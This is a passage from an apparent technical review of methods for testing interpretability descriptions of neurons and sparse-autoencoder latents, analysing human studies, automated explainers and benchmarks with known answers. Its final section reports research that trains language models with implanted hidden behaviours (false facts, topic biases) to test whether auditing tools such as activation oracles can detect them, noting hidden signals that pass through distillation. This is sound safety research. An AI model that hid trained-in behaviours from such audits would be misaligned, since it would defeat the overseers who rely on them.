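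People can also choose correctly for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to feathers, the images that activate it most will probably show birds. A participant who thinks the unit detects birds, or beaks, will still pick the right image nearly every time. A high score therefore shows that people can tell which images activate a unit, but they may not have identified what it responds to.

Participants can score above chance even without strongly activating examples. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the models but replaced those examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on a ViT. They still had the nine weakly activating images, so they could rule out whichever new image looked more like those.

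This matters when the differences between models are small. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the ViT 80 per cent. If we subtract the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the ViT about 26, which reverses their order. Colin and colleagues treat this as a correction of the ranking, but the reversal depends on the method of correction. A common alternative is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible:

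ResNet-50: (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.575

ViT: (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.569

The two models are now practically equal, so the control shows that the task can't rank models that differ by a few points. It doesn't show that the larger models were more interpretable all along.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants have no wrong option to eliminate. They studied SAE latents from the last layer of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled images. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained without such labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

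For each of 559 photographs, the experimenters selected the three latents that mattered most to the model's classification, yielding between 545 and 1,305 different latents per model. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Each participant saw a synthetic image that activated the latent, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active.

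In the prediction task, the participant clicked on the part of a new photograph where the latent should be active. Let p be the percentile of the clicked point among all the pixels of that photograph's heatmap, and p_μ the percentile of the heatmap's mean. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If the mean is at the 70th percentile and the click is at the 85th, the score is 0.75. A click on a point with average activation scores 0.5, whether the latent is active in one small spot or across the whole picture.

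In the writing task, participants described the latent in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A description's plausibility is its similarity, measured by CLIP, to the parts of the photographs that activate the latent. Agreement is the similarity, measured by a text model, between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
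|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score (× 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and agreement. This mismatch is a reason for caution about using human descriptions as ground truth.

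The size of ViT-B's lead in the table is uncertain because the heatmaps only estimate where a latent is active. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but its lead over both DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) shrank from more than six points to less than two. ViT-S fell below both, to 69.2.

Plausibility has a similar weakness, because CLIP is both the judge and one of the models under test. Other judges gave broadly similar results, but Colin and colleagues accept that an external model "cannot provide a direct ground-truth measure" of whether a description captures a feature. Agreement doesn't provide one either, since everyone might write "birds" for a latent that responds to feathers.

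Colin and colleagues also compared interpretability with performance on three visual benchmarks. They found no significant correlation and concluded that the two are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. For example, the correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, which is large but not significant with so few models.

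Interpretability correlated with how concentrated a model's latents were in one part of the image, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99 depending on the measure. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relation of this kind among individual units. Concentration may therefore help explain differences between models without predicting which units people will understand.

### More neurons or more judgements of each

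Before the main study, Colin and colleagues tested how best to spend a limited budget. They collected judgements on 80 DINOv2 neurons, then repeatedly recalculated the average score from part of the data. The last column gives the standard deviation of these averages.

| Neurons | Judgements used for each neuron | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 0.029 |
| 30 | All | 0.014 |
| 60 | All | 0.006 |
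| 80 | 1 image, 1 judgement | 0.038 |
| 80 | 1 image, 3 judgements | 0.028 |
| 80 | 10 images, 1 judgement each | 0.008 |

They concluded that covering more neurons is better than judging each one more often. This is probably right, but the rows use different numbers of judgements, so not every comparison is fair. The settings suggest that the full data had ten images per neuron and three judgements per image. If so, 30 neurons with all their judgements require 900 judgements and give a standard deviation of 0.014, while all 80 neurons with one judgement per image require only 800 and give 0.008, which supports the conclusion. With 240 to 300 judgements, the two approaches are about equal.

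The row for 60 neurons also looks more precise than it should, because those 60 make up three-quarters of the 80 they are compared with. The rows for 10 and 30 neurons imply that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1. An average over 60 neurons drawn from a large layer would then have a standard error of about 0.1 / √60, or 0.013, roughly twice the figure in the table. These figures all concern the average for a model, and covering more neurons doesn't make any particular neuron's label more reliable.

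### What the vision studies show about scale

Only Zimmermann and colleagues tested scale directly, and they found no benefit. Colin and colleagues kept model size almost constant. They compared sizes only once, ViT-S against ViT-B, and the larger model had better click scores and agreement and about the same plausibility. The foundation models learned from different data with different training objectives, so their lower scores can't be attributed to the amount of data. The newer study strengthens the evidence that more capable vision models are not automatically easier to understand, but it adds very little evidence about the effect of size.

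Colin and colleagues cite their previous work, in which studying single neurons hid differences between models because superposition affects some models more than others. If larger models have clearer features but spread them across more neurons, a test of single neurons could miss the improvement, which is a reason to be careful with the earlier result.

We can't learn much about language models from either study. OpenAI's automated scores fell as its subject models grew, while the human scores for vision models stayed level. These results don't conflict, because both the models and the tests differed. The largest vision model in Zimmermann and colleagues' study is also far smaller than GPT-2 XL. People can take in nine photographs at a glance, but a neuron in a language model may depend on a word several sentences earlier, or may be easy to describe only by its effect on the output.

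With a prediction task for text, the score would at least not depend on the explainer's ability. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) measures latents without written descriptions for this reason, but such a test can't show whether a particular description is true.

### Rating a description on more than the top images

Most crowdsourced studies of neuron descriptions show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask how well the description matches them. Like detection and fuzzing, this method favours descriptions that are too broad. For example, raters would approve "animals" for a neuron that activates only on golden retrievers.

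*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026) avoids this by hiding the activations from the raters. Each rater sees a description and 15 images, and selects those that contain the concept. The experimenters then estimate the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset. This is like the simulation score with people instead of a simulator, except that people say only whether the concept is present.

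Labelling all 50,000 images in the dataset, with three raters per image at $0.004 per judgement, would cost $600 for a single description. A small random sample would be cheap, but it might not contain the concept at all. To choose a better sample, Oikarinen and colleagues write the correlation as an average over all N images,

ρ = (1/N) Σ aᵢcᵢ

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and cᵢ is the label, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images where the product is large matter most, so the method picks them more often, using SigLIP to guess the label in advance. If image i has probability qᵢ of being picked, its contribution is divided by N × qᵢ, so that frequently picked images don't count for too much.

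In an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), this method needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept, so it is greatest where an automated system could have supplied the labels anyway. In simulations with 180 images, Oikarinen and colleagues found that the average error fell from 68 to 9 per cent for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, but stayed at 27 per cent for those it recognised little better than chance.

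#### Agreement between raters

To measure how often raters make mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine people label each of 300 images per neuron. They estimated that an individual rater differed from the ImageNet label 13 per cent of the time. Some of these differences may come from errors in ImageNet or ambiguous images. If raters err independently at this rate, two of them will agree on about 77 per cent of images (0.87² + 0.13²).

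Rater errors make labels for rare concepts very unreliable. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, and we label all 50,000 by a majority vote of three raters. The vote is wrong 4.6 per cent of the time, which gives about 48 correct positives and 2,300 false ones. A neuron that activated equally on those 50 images and no others would have a correlation of only 0.14 with these labels, even though the concept describes it perfectly.

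The remedy is to take into account how rare the concept is. Let β be the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has rated it, η the error rate, and k the number of raters out of m who select the image. Then Bayes' rule gives

P(concept present) = β(1−η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1−η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1−β)ηᵏ(1−η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

With β at 0.05 and η at 0.13, an image has a probability of 0.94 if all three raters select it and 0.26 if only two do. A majority vote would treat the two cases alike. A hybrid version replaces the fixed β with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

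The final study used three raters and 180 images per description, giving 540 judgements. On the five test neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues expected this to leave an error of about 25 per cent in the correlation when using the fixed β, and about 20 per cent when using SigLIP's estimates. They also found that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgements per description, so the final study's purely human scores may be less accurate than automated ones. However, the test neurons had simple concepts that an image–text model should recognise easily, and people may have a greater advantage on harder concepts.

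#### Which methods write the best descriptions

The study compared five methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two models. Linear Explanations, here limited to one concept per neuron, chooses the concept that best fits the full range of activations. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match neurons with concepts, and INVERT chooses concepts from the dataset's labels. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use large language models to write descriptions, and MAIA can also run experiments on the neuron. The table gives the average correlations.

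| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ViT-B/16, people only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. With SigLIP's estimates, its lead over every other method was statistically significant. But this version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so the comparison may favour it. With human ratings alone, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant for either model, although its lead over the other three methods was. I trust the claim that it beat the methods based on language models more than the claim that it beat CLIP-Dissect.

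Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods did badly because they focus on the top activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of the descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. The raters were not experts, which could also have favoured simple descriptions over technical ones.

Even the best correlations are only around 0.2. As with automated scores, the cause could be the descriptions or the neurons. Mistakes by the raters could also contribute, as the example of the 50 images shows. The ranking is more informative than the scores because the same raters judged all five methods.

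### People against an automated explainer

A person who writes a description might do better than one who only rates it. Bills and colleagues found GPT-4's descriptions worse than people's, while EleutherAI later reported that descriptions of SAE latents by people and by language models were similar. The research organisation Transluce made the most detailed comparison, and the automated descriptions scored higher.

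*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) describes all 458,752 neurons in the hidden layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and a simulator picked the one that best predicted the activations. The paper describes positive and negative activations separately because Llama's neurons can have both.

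Four experts each described a few neurons, and the one with consistently higher scores went on to compete with the explainer by describing 100 random neurons. This annotator, one of the paper's authors, saw the same kind of excerpts as the explainer but none of its descriptions. The annotator could also check each attempt against the simulator and revise it, and spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron, writing about three versions.

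On new excerpts, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons, and the difference in averages was statistically significant.

One explanation is that the human descriptions were worse. The explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron, which can make a large difference. For one neuron, Choi and colleagues show five candidates with scores from 0.01 to 0.86. The best was that the neuron activates on word fragments such as "ab" and "stab", and the worst was that it responds to technical terms. Someone who writes three versions in under four minutes could easily miss the word-fragment pattern.

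The other explanation is that the simulator is biased towards machine-written text. Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned it on descriptions from a similar explainer, and they warn that it could have learned patterns that people can't interpret. They therefore repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, which had no such training. The automated descriptions still averaged 0.38 against 0.34 for the human ones, and scored higher on 65 of the 100 neurons. The automated average was about 11 or 12 per cent higher in both comparisons, so the fine-tuning can't easily explain the whole difference. But Llama-3.1-70B is also a language model, and may predict better from descriptions written in the style of one.

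One of their examples shows how much wording might matter. For a neuron that activates on text about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward, the automated description was "technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by three examples, and it scored 0.83. The human description was "terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by seven examples, and it scored 0.74. Both identify the same subject, but their scores differ by 0.09, more than the 0.06 between the two averages.

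To find out whether the person or the model was more often right, someone would have to give both of them neurons whose correct descriptions were known beforehand. The human descriptions can't settle the question, because the annotator was also trying to raise the simulator's score. The excerpts can't settle it either, because they mostly came from the neurons' highest activations and so would seldom expose a description that was too broad. More annotators would show whether this one was unusually good or bad at the task, but their descriptions would be scored using the same simulator.

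## Neurons and networks whose functions are known in advance

One way to get known answers is to apply the methods to a system that people designed and fully understand.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a simulator could compute the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the transistors as if they were neurons.

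They first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of the three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, so it would be a mistake to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network. If switching off a neuron damages only the model's answers about dates, the neuron may still do something much more general that the other test questions happened not to require.

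Jonas and Kording also measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the most recent pixel. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, although none of the paper's five examples has a direct role in setting the brightness. They think the pattern probably comes from differences between stages of the game. "Switches on after bright pixels" would therefore be an accurate input claim and score well on these recordings, but it would be a poor guide to what the transistor does.

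A third method tests whether activity in one part of the chip helps predict later activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers, which store small numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. When the chip ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Engineers know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could recognise all these errors, which might have passed as discoveries in a study of a brain.

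The failure was partly due to the choice of games. Jonas and Kording point out that they might have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. A method can fail on a known system because the experimenter chose an uninformative task.

A processor is also very different from a neural network. Interpretability researchers have built test cases that are more like neural networks, and the claims each case can test depend on where its right answer comes from.

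### Functions that researchers write

The most direct approach is to write a function, hide it, and test whether a method can describe it. OpenAI made 19 "neuron puzzles" of this kind for its 2023 work on GPT-2 XL. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) is much larger, with over 2,000 functions. Of these, 1,000 take numbers, 1,000 take strings of letters, and 200 imitate neurons. Among the imitated neurons, 140 respond to one concept and 60 respond to either of two, like a simple polysemantic neuron. The remaining functions return facts, such as the colour of a gemstone.

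One function returns the capital of a country, except that it returns "undefined" for any country in South America. To build it, Schwettmann and colleagues took the relation between countries and capitals from Wikidata, a public database, and instructed the language model Vicuna-13B to apply the rule and its exception. The explainer doesn't see these instructions and has to describe the function using only the inputs it submits and the outputs it receives. For example, it might submit Japan, Mexico and Peru and receive "Tokyo", "Mexico City" and "undefined".

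A second version of Vicuna, trained as a judge, reads the description and three input-output pairs. One pair comes from the function, such as Germany and Berlin, and the other two come from different functions, such as Germany and Europe, or ruby and red. The judge picks the pair that fits the description. Each function has ten of these questions, and for this function two involve the exception, such as Peru and "undefined".

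Suppose the explainer never tries a South American country and writes "returns the capital of a country". The judge should still answer the eight ordinary questions correctly, so the score will be at least 0.8. If the judge guesses on the other two, the expected score is (8 + 2/3) / 10, or about 0.87. The test penalises the missing exception only slightly, which matters if people most want to find exceptions. Schwettmann and colleagues included them because biased training data might make a real network behave differently on some of its inputs.

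GPT-4, the best explainer, was tested in up to three ways. It could choose its own inputs, work from a fixed list of ten examples, or start from the list and then experiment. Guessing would score 0.33 on the questions put to the judge.

| Functions | Form of answer | Chooses own inputs | Fixed examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 0.33 | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | – | – |
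| Strings | Description | 0.82 | – | – |
| Concepts | Description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations | Description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the best agent fails to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. How bad that is depends a lot on the scoring. The two rows for strings cover the same functions, but the code has to reproduce the outputs exactly, while a description only has to lead the judge to the right pair out of three. Even when researchers know the function exactly, they still have to decide how complete a description must be to count as correct.

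The row for concepts shows a different problem. When GPT-4 chose its own inputs, it often started with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to *The New York Times* or to arachnids. The fixed list of ten words includes two relevant ones, and GPT-4's score rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it was given the list. GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.39 to 0.88 with the list and further experiments. Many of the failures therefore occurred because the models didn't find an input that activated the function, not because they couldn't describe it.

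Even in *FIND*, the labels don't describe the concept functions exactly. Each function returns Vicuna's probability that a word is associated with the concept, and Vicuna doesn't follow the label perfectly. For "road transport", it gave 0.98 to "car" and "bus", but only 0.41 to "bicycle" and 0.13 to "train". GPT-4 described the function as responding to ground transportation vehicles, which is slightly too broad because trains travel on the ground too. But "road transport" isn't quite right either, since bicycles use roads. Across all 140 concepts, the average output was 0.85 for words that people associated with the concept and 0.08 for words associated with other concepts. The labels are therefore good approximations, but an explainer that described Vicuna's behaviour more precisely could still score lower for departing from them.

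MAIA, one of the methods in the comparison by human raters, was tested in a similar way on synthetic vision neurons built from a model that finds named objects in pictures. Some respond to one object, some to either of two, and some to an object only when another is also present. The last kind is useful because a description can name the right object and still leave out the condition.

#### Testing a score as well as a description

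SASC, the method that summarises short phrases and then tests the summary on new text, had its own set of known functions. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, made 54 of them, each from a key phrase such as "related to math". An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. If e(x) is the vector for text x and e(k) the vector for the key phrase, the function is

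f(x) = −‖e(x) − e(k)‖

The output is highest when the text is closest in meaning to the phrase. SASC has access to the outputs but not the phrase, and the experimenters judged by hand whether its description meant essentially the same thing as the phrase.

The experimenters tested SASC under three conditions. In the first, the phrases it summarised came from text on the right subject. In the second, they came from a randomly chosen dataset, which might contain little about the subject. In the third, the experimenters added noise with a standard deviation three times that of the function's outputs. They also ran a simpler version of SASC that summarises the phrases but does not test the summaries on new text.

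| Condition | SASC | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the right subject | 88% | 75% |
| Text from a random dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy outputs | 68% | 46% |

The difference between the columns is 13 points in the first two conditions and 22 with noise. SASC generates five candidate descriptions, generates new text from each, and keeps the description whose text activates the function most, so these differences are evidence that its score helps to select true descriptions. Descriptions with higher scores were also more often correct. Both results required functions that were known in advance. Perhaps the best reason to have such functions is that an experimenter can use them to check the score, and then use the score on neurons whose functions are unknown.

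The success rate is less informative about real neurons. Singh and colleagues used GPT-3 and found that more capable models did better, so a current model might recover more than 88 per cent. But all 54 functions have a short correct description, as SASC assumes. The 88 per cent is roughly an estimate of r, the recognition rate in the formula for comparing layers. The test can't estimate f, the rate of wrong passes, because that would require functions with no short description.

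Some of SASC's wrong answers were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", but for "ungrammatical" it gave only "language". Singh and colleagues suggest that short phrases may not have captured the pattern, or that the function may not have represented its key phrase properly. The second seems quite likely for "ungrammatical". An embedding model places texts by meaning, so the texts closest to that word might be about grammar rather than badly written. In that case the label "ungrammatical" would be wrong, and it would be unfair to count SASC's answer as an error.

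### Output neurons of image classifiers

Some neurons in trained networks have a known role because of their position. For example, an image classifier is trained to make the output neuron for the correct class the most active. The neuron's effect is also clear, since its activation is the network's score for that class.

*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) tested its explainer on the first 100 output neurons of ResNet-50. The explainer takes the 50 images that activate a neuron most, keeps 36 that look alike, and prompts GPT-4V to identify what they have in common. It gave an interpretable concept for 99 neurons, compared with 11 for the earlier method FALCON. The paper's examples show that a concept can be interpretable without being correct.

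| Class | Description |
|---|---|
| Goldfish | Goldfish |
| Great white shark | Sharks |
| Tiger shark | Sharks |
| Hammerhead | Sharks |
| Electric ray | Spotted creatures |
| Cock | Red combs on chickens |
| Tench | People holding fish |

Three neurons with different functions have the same description, "sharks." Someone who saw only that description would have no reason to doubt it, because all the top images show sharks.

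Hoang and colleagues also propose a score, but it could miss this problem. The score is the probability that a generated image of the concept activates the neuron more than a generated image of something closely related. For "golden retriever", the related images would show other breeds of dog, which makes the test harder than one with random images. For "sharks", they would show things like rays or whales. A tiger shark neuron would probably respond more to sharks in general than to rays or whales, so the description "sharks" could score well even though the class label shows that it is too broad.

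In the last row of the table, the description "people holding fish" may be closer to the truth than the class name "tench" (a freshwater fish) if ResNet-50 is one of the image models that recognise fish by anglers' fingers. The class is what the network was supposed to learn, which may differ from what the neuron responds to. An experimenter could test this by showing the network tench in a pond and people holding other kinds of fish. Class labels are therefore useful for scoring descriptions only where the network has learned the class in the way people understand it.

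Output neurons can also check a scoring method. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, score a description by generating images of it and comparing the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of their two measures is the AUROC for telling the generated images from the photographs by the neuron's activation. The other is

MAD = (average on generated images − average on photographs) / standard deviation on photographs

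For the output neurons of ResNet-18, the true class names had an average AUROC of 0.98 and an average MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for randomly chosen class names. The method clearly passes this necessary check, but telling a true label from a random one is easy, and the result doesn't establish that the method could tell "tiger shark" from "sharks".

### Labels for inputs

For hidden neurons, researchers often have labels for the inputs rather than for the neurons' functions. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses photographs in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object or material. It compares these areas with the areas where a neuron is active and gives the neuron the label with the highest overlap, measured by intersection over union (IoU).

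Suppose people have marked 100 pixels as "dog" in a photograph, and a neuron is active on 80 of them and nowhere else. The IoU is 80/100, or 0.8. But the neuron might respond to fur, in which case it would be just as active on a cat. The labels are ground truth for what the photograph shows, not for what the neuron responds to. They can show that "dog" is the wrong description if the neuron stays inactive on dogs, but they can show that it is right only if the photographs also include the other things the neuron might be responding to.

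Generated images have the same limitation. When *CoSy*'s image generator draws a shark, we know the picture shows a shark, but we don't know what a hidden neuron responds to in it. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a newer explainer, shows how misleading this can be. It has a language model propose a concept, generates images of it, and measures how strongly they activate the neuron. The model receives the result and proposes another concept, for ten rounds. On hidden neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, *LINE* achieved an average AUROC of 0.97 under *CoSy*, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect.

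For the same neurons and descriptions, Zaigrajew and colleagues also computed the correlation between each neuron's activations on real images and the similarity of those images to the description, as measured by SigLIP. The average was only 0.08. Both results can be right, because a concept may activate a neuron strongly and still account for very little of its activity over a whole dataset. But *LINE* also selects its descriptions for high activation on generated images, which is close to what *CoSy* measures, so its *CoSy* result is partly due to optimising for the test.

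The two tests can rank explainers differently. On two networks trained to recognise places, *LINE* had higher AUROC than Describe-and-Dissect (0.93 against 0.85 and 0.94 against 0.84), but Describe-and-Dissect had higher correlations (0.064 against 0.051 and 0.057 against 0.036). Nobody knows the correct descriptions of these hidden neurons, and SigLIP also makes mistakes, so the correlations don't establish which explainer is better.

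#### Annotations from biology

Labels are more useful when experts made them for another purpose and they cover details that an explainer could get wrong. For example, biologists have spent decades annotating where proteins bind metals or carry out reactions. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used these annotations to test descriptions of SAE latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure.

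They began with 141 latents and kept 17 that passed an intruder test, in which a language model has to find the one example that does not activate the latent. Over all the trials, the language model was right 34.3 per cent of the time, and a rule that used only the amino acids was right 36.3 per cent of the time. As with Chen's rules for fuzzing, most of the score could be achieved without understanding the context.

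For the 17 latents, a language model wrote descriptions such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues". Jedryszek and Crook divided each description into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its surroundings, and tested the second by its enrichment:

enrichment = share of activating positions that have the annotation / share of all positions with the same amino acid that have it

For example, if 1 in 100 histidines (one of the amino acids) binds zinc, but 1 in 10 of the histidines that activate a latent does, the enrichment is 10. If the comparison included other amino acids, a latent that responded to every histidine would look like a zinc detector, because zinc often binds to histidine.

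All the claims about amino acids passed, which is unsurprising because the amino acids were highlighted in the language model's input. Of the 16 claims about surroundings that the annotations could test, 11 passed. The other five lacked support even though the accompanying claim about the amino acid was right. Some of these five may still be true, since some of the tests had little statistical power.

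A description can also be incomplete even when its enrichment is high. One latent responds to the histidine in a motif (His-Arg-Asp) found in some enzymes, with an enrichment of 114. Within the proteins that contain the motif, it activated on no other histidine. But it detected only 9 of the 23 motifs in the data, a recall of 39 per cent. The description "the histidine of this motif" is therefore too broad, and it is unknown how the nine detected motifs differ from the other 14.

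Jedryszek and Crook are clear that enrichment is only an association. The annotations describe proteins, so a latent could track zinc binding even if Boltz-1 never uses that information to predict a structure. Testing whether Boltz-1 uses it would require intervening on the latent.

### Networks and activations with a known structure

Researchers who build a whole network can know how each part works and how it affects the output. *Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Because the program determines the weights, an experimenter can look up which part of the network holds which variable. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their transformers. Unlike the model in *MIB*'s addition task, which was only hypothesised to use the experimenter's algorithm, a compiled transformer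 is known to use it, so all three claims in a description (input, effect and mechanism) have right answers.

Compiled weights may look nothing like trained ones. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) trains small transformers to follow a chosen program internally, so the program still provides the ground truth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, note that *InterpBench* is meant for finding circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out a task, and can't be used directly to test SAEs.

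Their own benchmark leaves out the network and generates activations from known features. Each activation is a sum of directions:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (usually zero), and b is a fixed offset. There are 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, as in the superposition hypothesis. On average, 34 features are active at once.

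Earlier synthetic tests of SAEs often had fewer than ten features, each active independently of the others. In *SynthSAEBench*, 10,880 of the features belong to trees. To use invented names, a "golden retriever" feature can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together if they have the same parent. Some features also tend to occur together, and the most common feature is active hundreds of times as often as the rarest.

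Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on these activations, each with 4,096 latents. They matched each latent to the known feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the latent detected it. The Matryoshka SAE, whose training requires the first part of the dictionary to work on its own, did best, with an average F1 that peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information was linearly available in the activations and the SAEs missed some of it.

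The two averages aren't quite comparable. The probes covered the 4,096 most common features, while the latents covered whichever features they matched best. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so they couldn't give each feature its own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. They conclude that the poor performance is due to the SAEs, not to the hypothesis that features are directions. This is right for these activations, where the hypothesis is true by construction, but their main comparison doesn't show how much of the shortfall would disappear if the SAEs had more latents.

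The most useful result is that an SAE can get better at reconstruction, the usual measure of its success, while getting worse at recovering the features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the experimenters reduced the number of dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and matched the features even worse. They were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. On a real language model, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction and might well have taken it for progress.

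*SynthSAEBench* can therefore test whether an SAE finds the right units to describe. Like the synthetic activations in Chanin's audit, it can't test an explainer. It also can't test claims about effects, because its activations don't feed into anything.

### Networks trained to behave in a known way

A model organism is a language model that researchers trained to show some unusual behaviour, so that they can test whether a method discovers it. The model learned its weights in training and processes ordinary text, so it is closer to the systems people care about than a compiled program is. The researchers know what the whole model does, but not which neurons are responsible.

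Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) whether the way a behaviour is trained into a model affects how easy that behaviour is to find. They trained 61 models from two small base models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, using three harmless behaviours. One group learned false facts about baking cakes, another favoured Italian dishes whenever the subject was food, and the third mentioned submarines in any discussion of the military.

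Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents that imply it, such as news articles. Others learned from pairs of better and worse responses, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This training usually comes after the model is otherwise finished. In an "integrated" version, the researchers instead changed part of the data in OLMo's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

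They also trained another 96 models by distillation, in which a fresh model learns the behaviour only from the responses of a model that already has it. They always chose a student from the other base model, because hidden signals can pass between models of the same origin.

A model that shows a behaviour more often may be easier to diagnose. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's.

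One of the four methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle received activations from prompts unrelated to the behaviour. A second language model, which was not told the behaviour, guessed it from the oracle's answers. The table shows how often the guesses were correct.

| How the models acquired the behaviour | Success |
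|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teacher learned from conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation, teacher learned from documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teacher learned from DPO after training | 6.0% |
| Distillation, teacher learned from integrated DPO | 4.8% |

The same oracle might therefore look fairly good or nearly useless, depending on how someone made the test models. The researchers suggest that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model. A distilled model learns from ordinary-looking responses and would not inherit them. Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in different orders, the scores hardly changed, although this behaviour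 was hard to detect in general, so the scores had less room to change.

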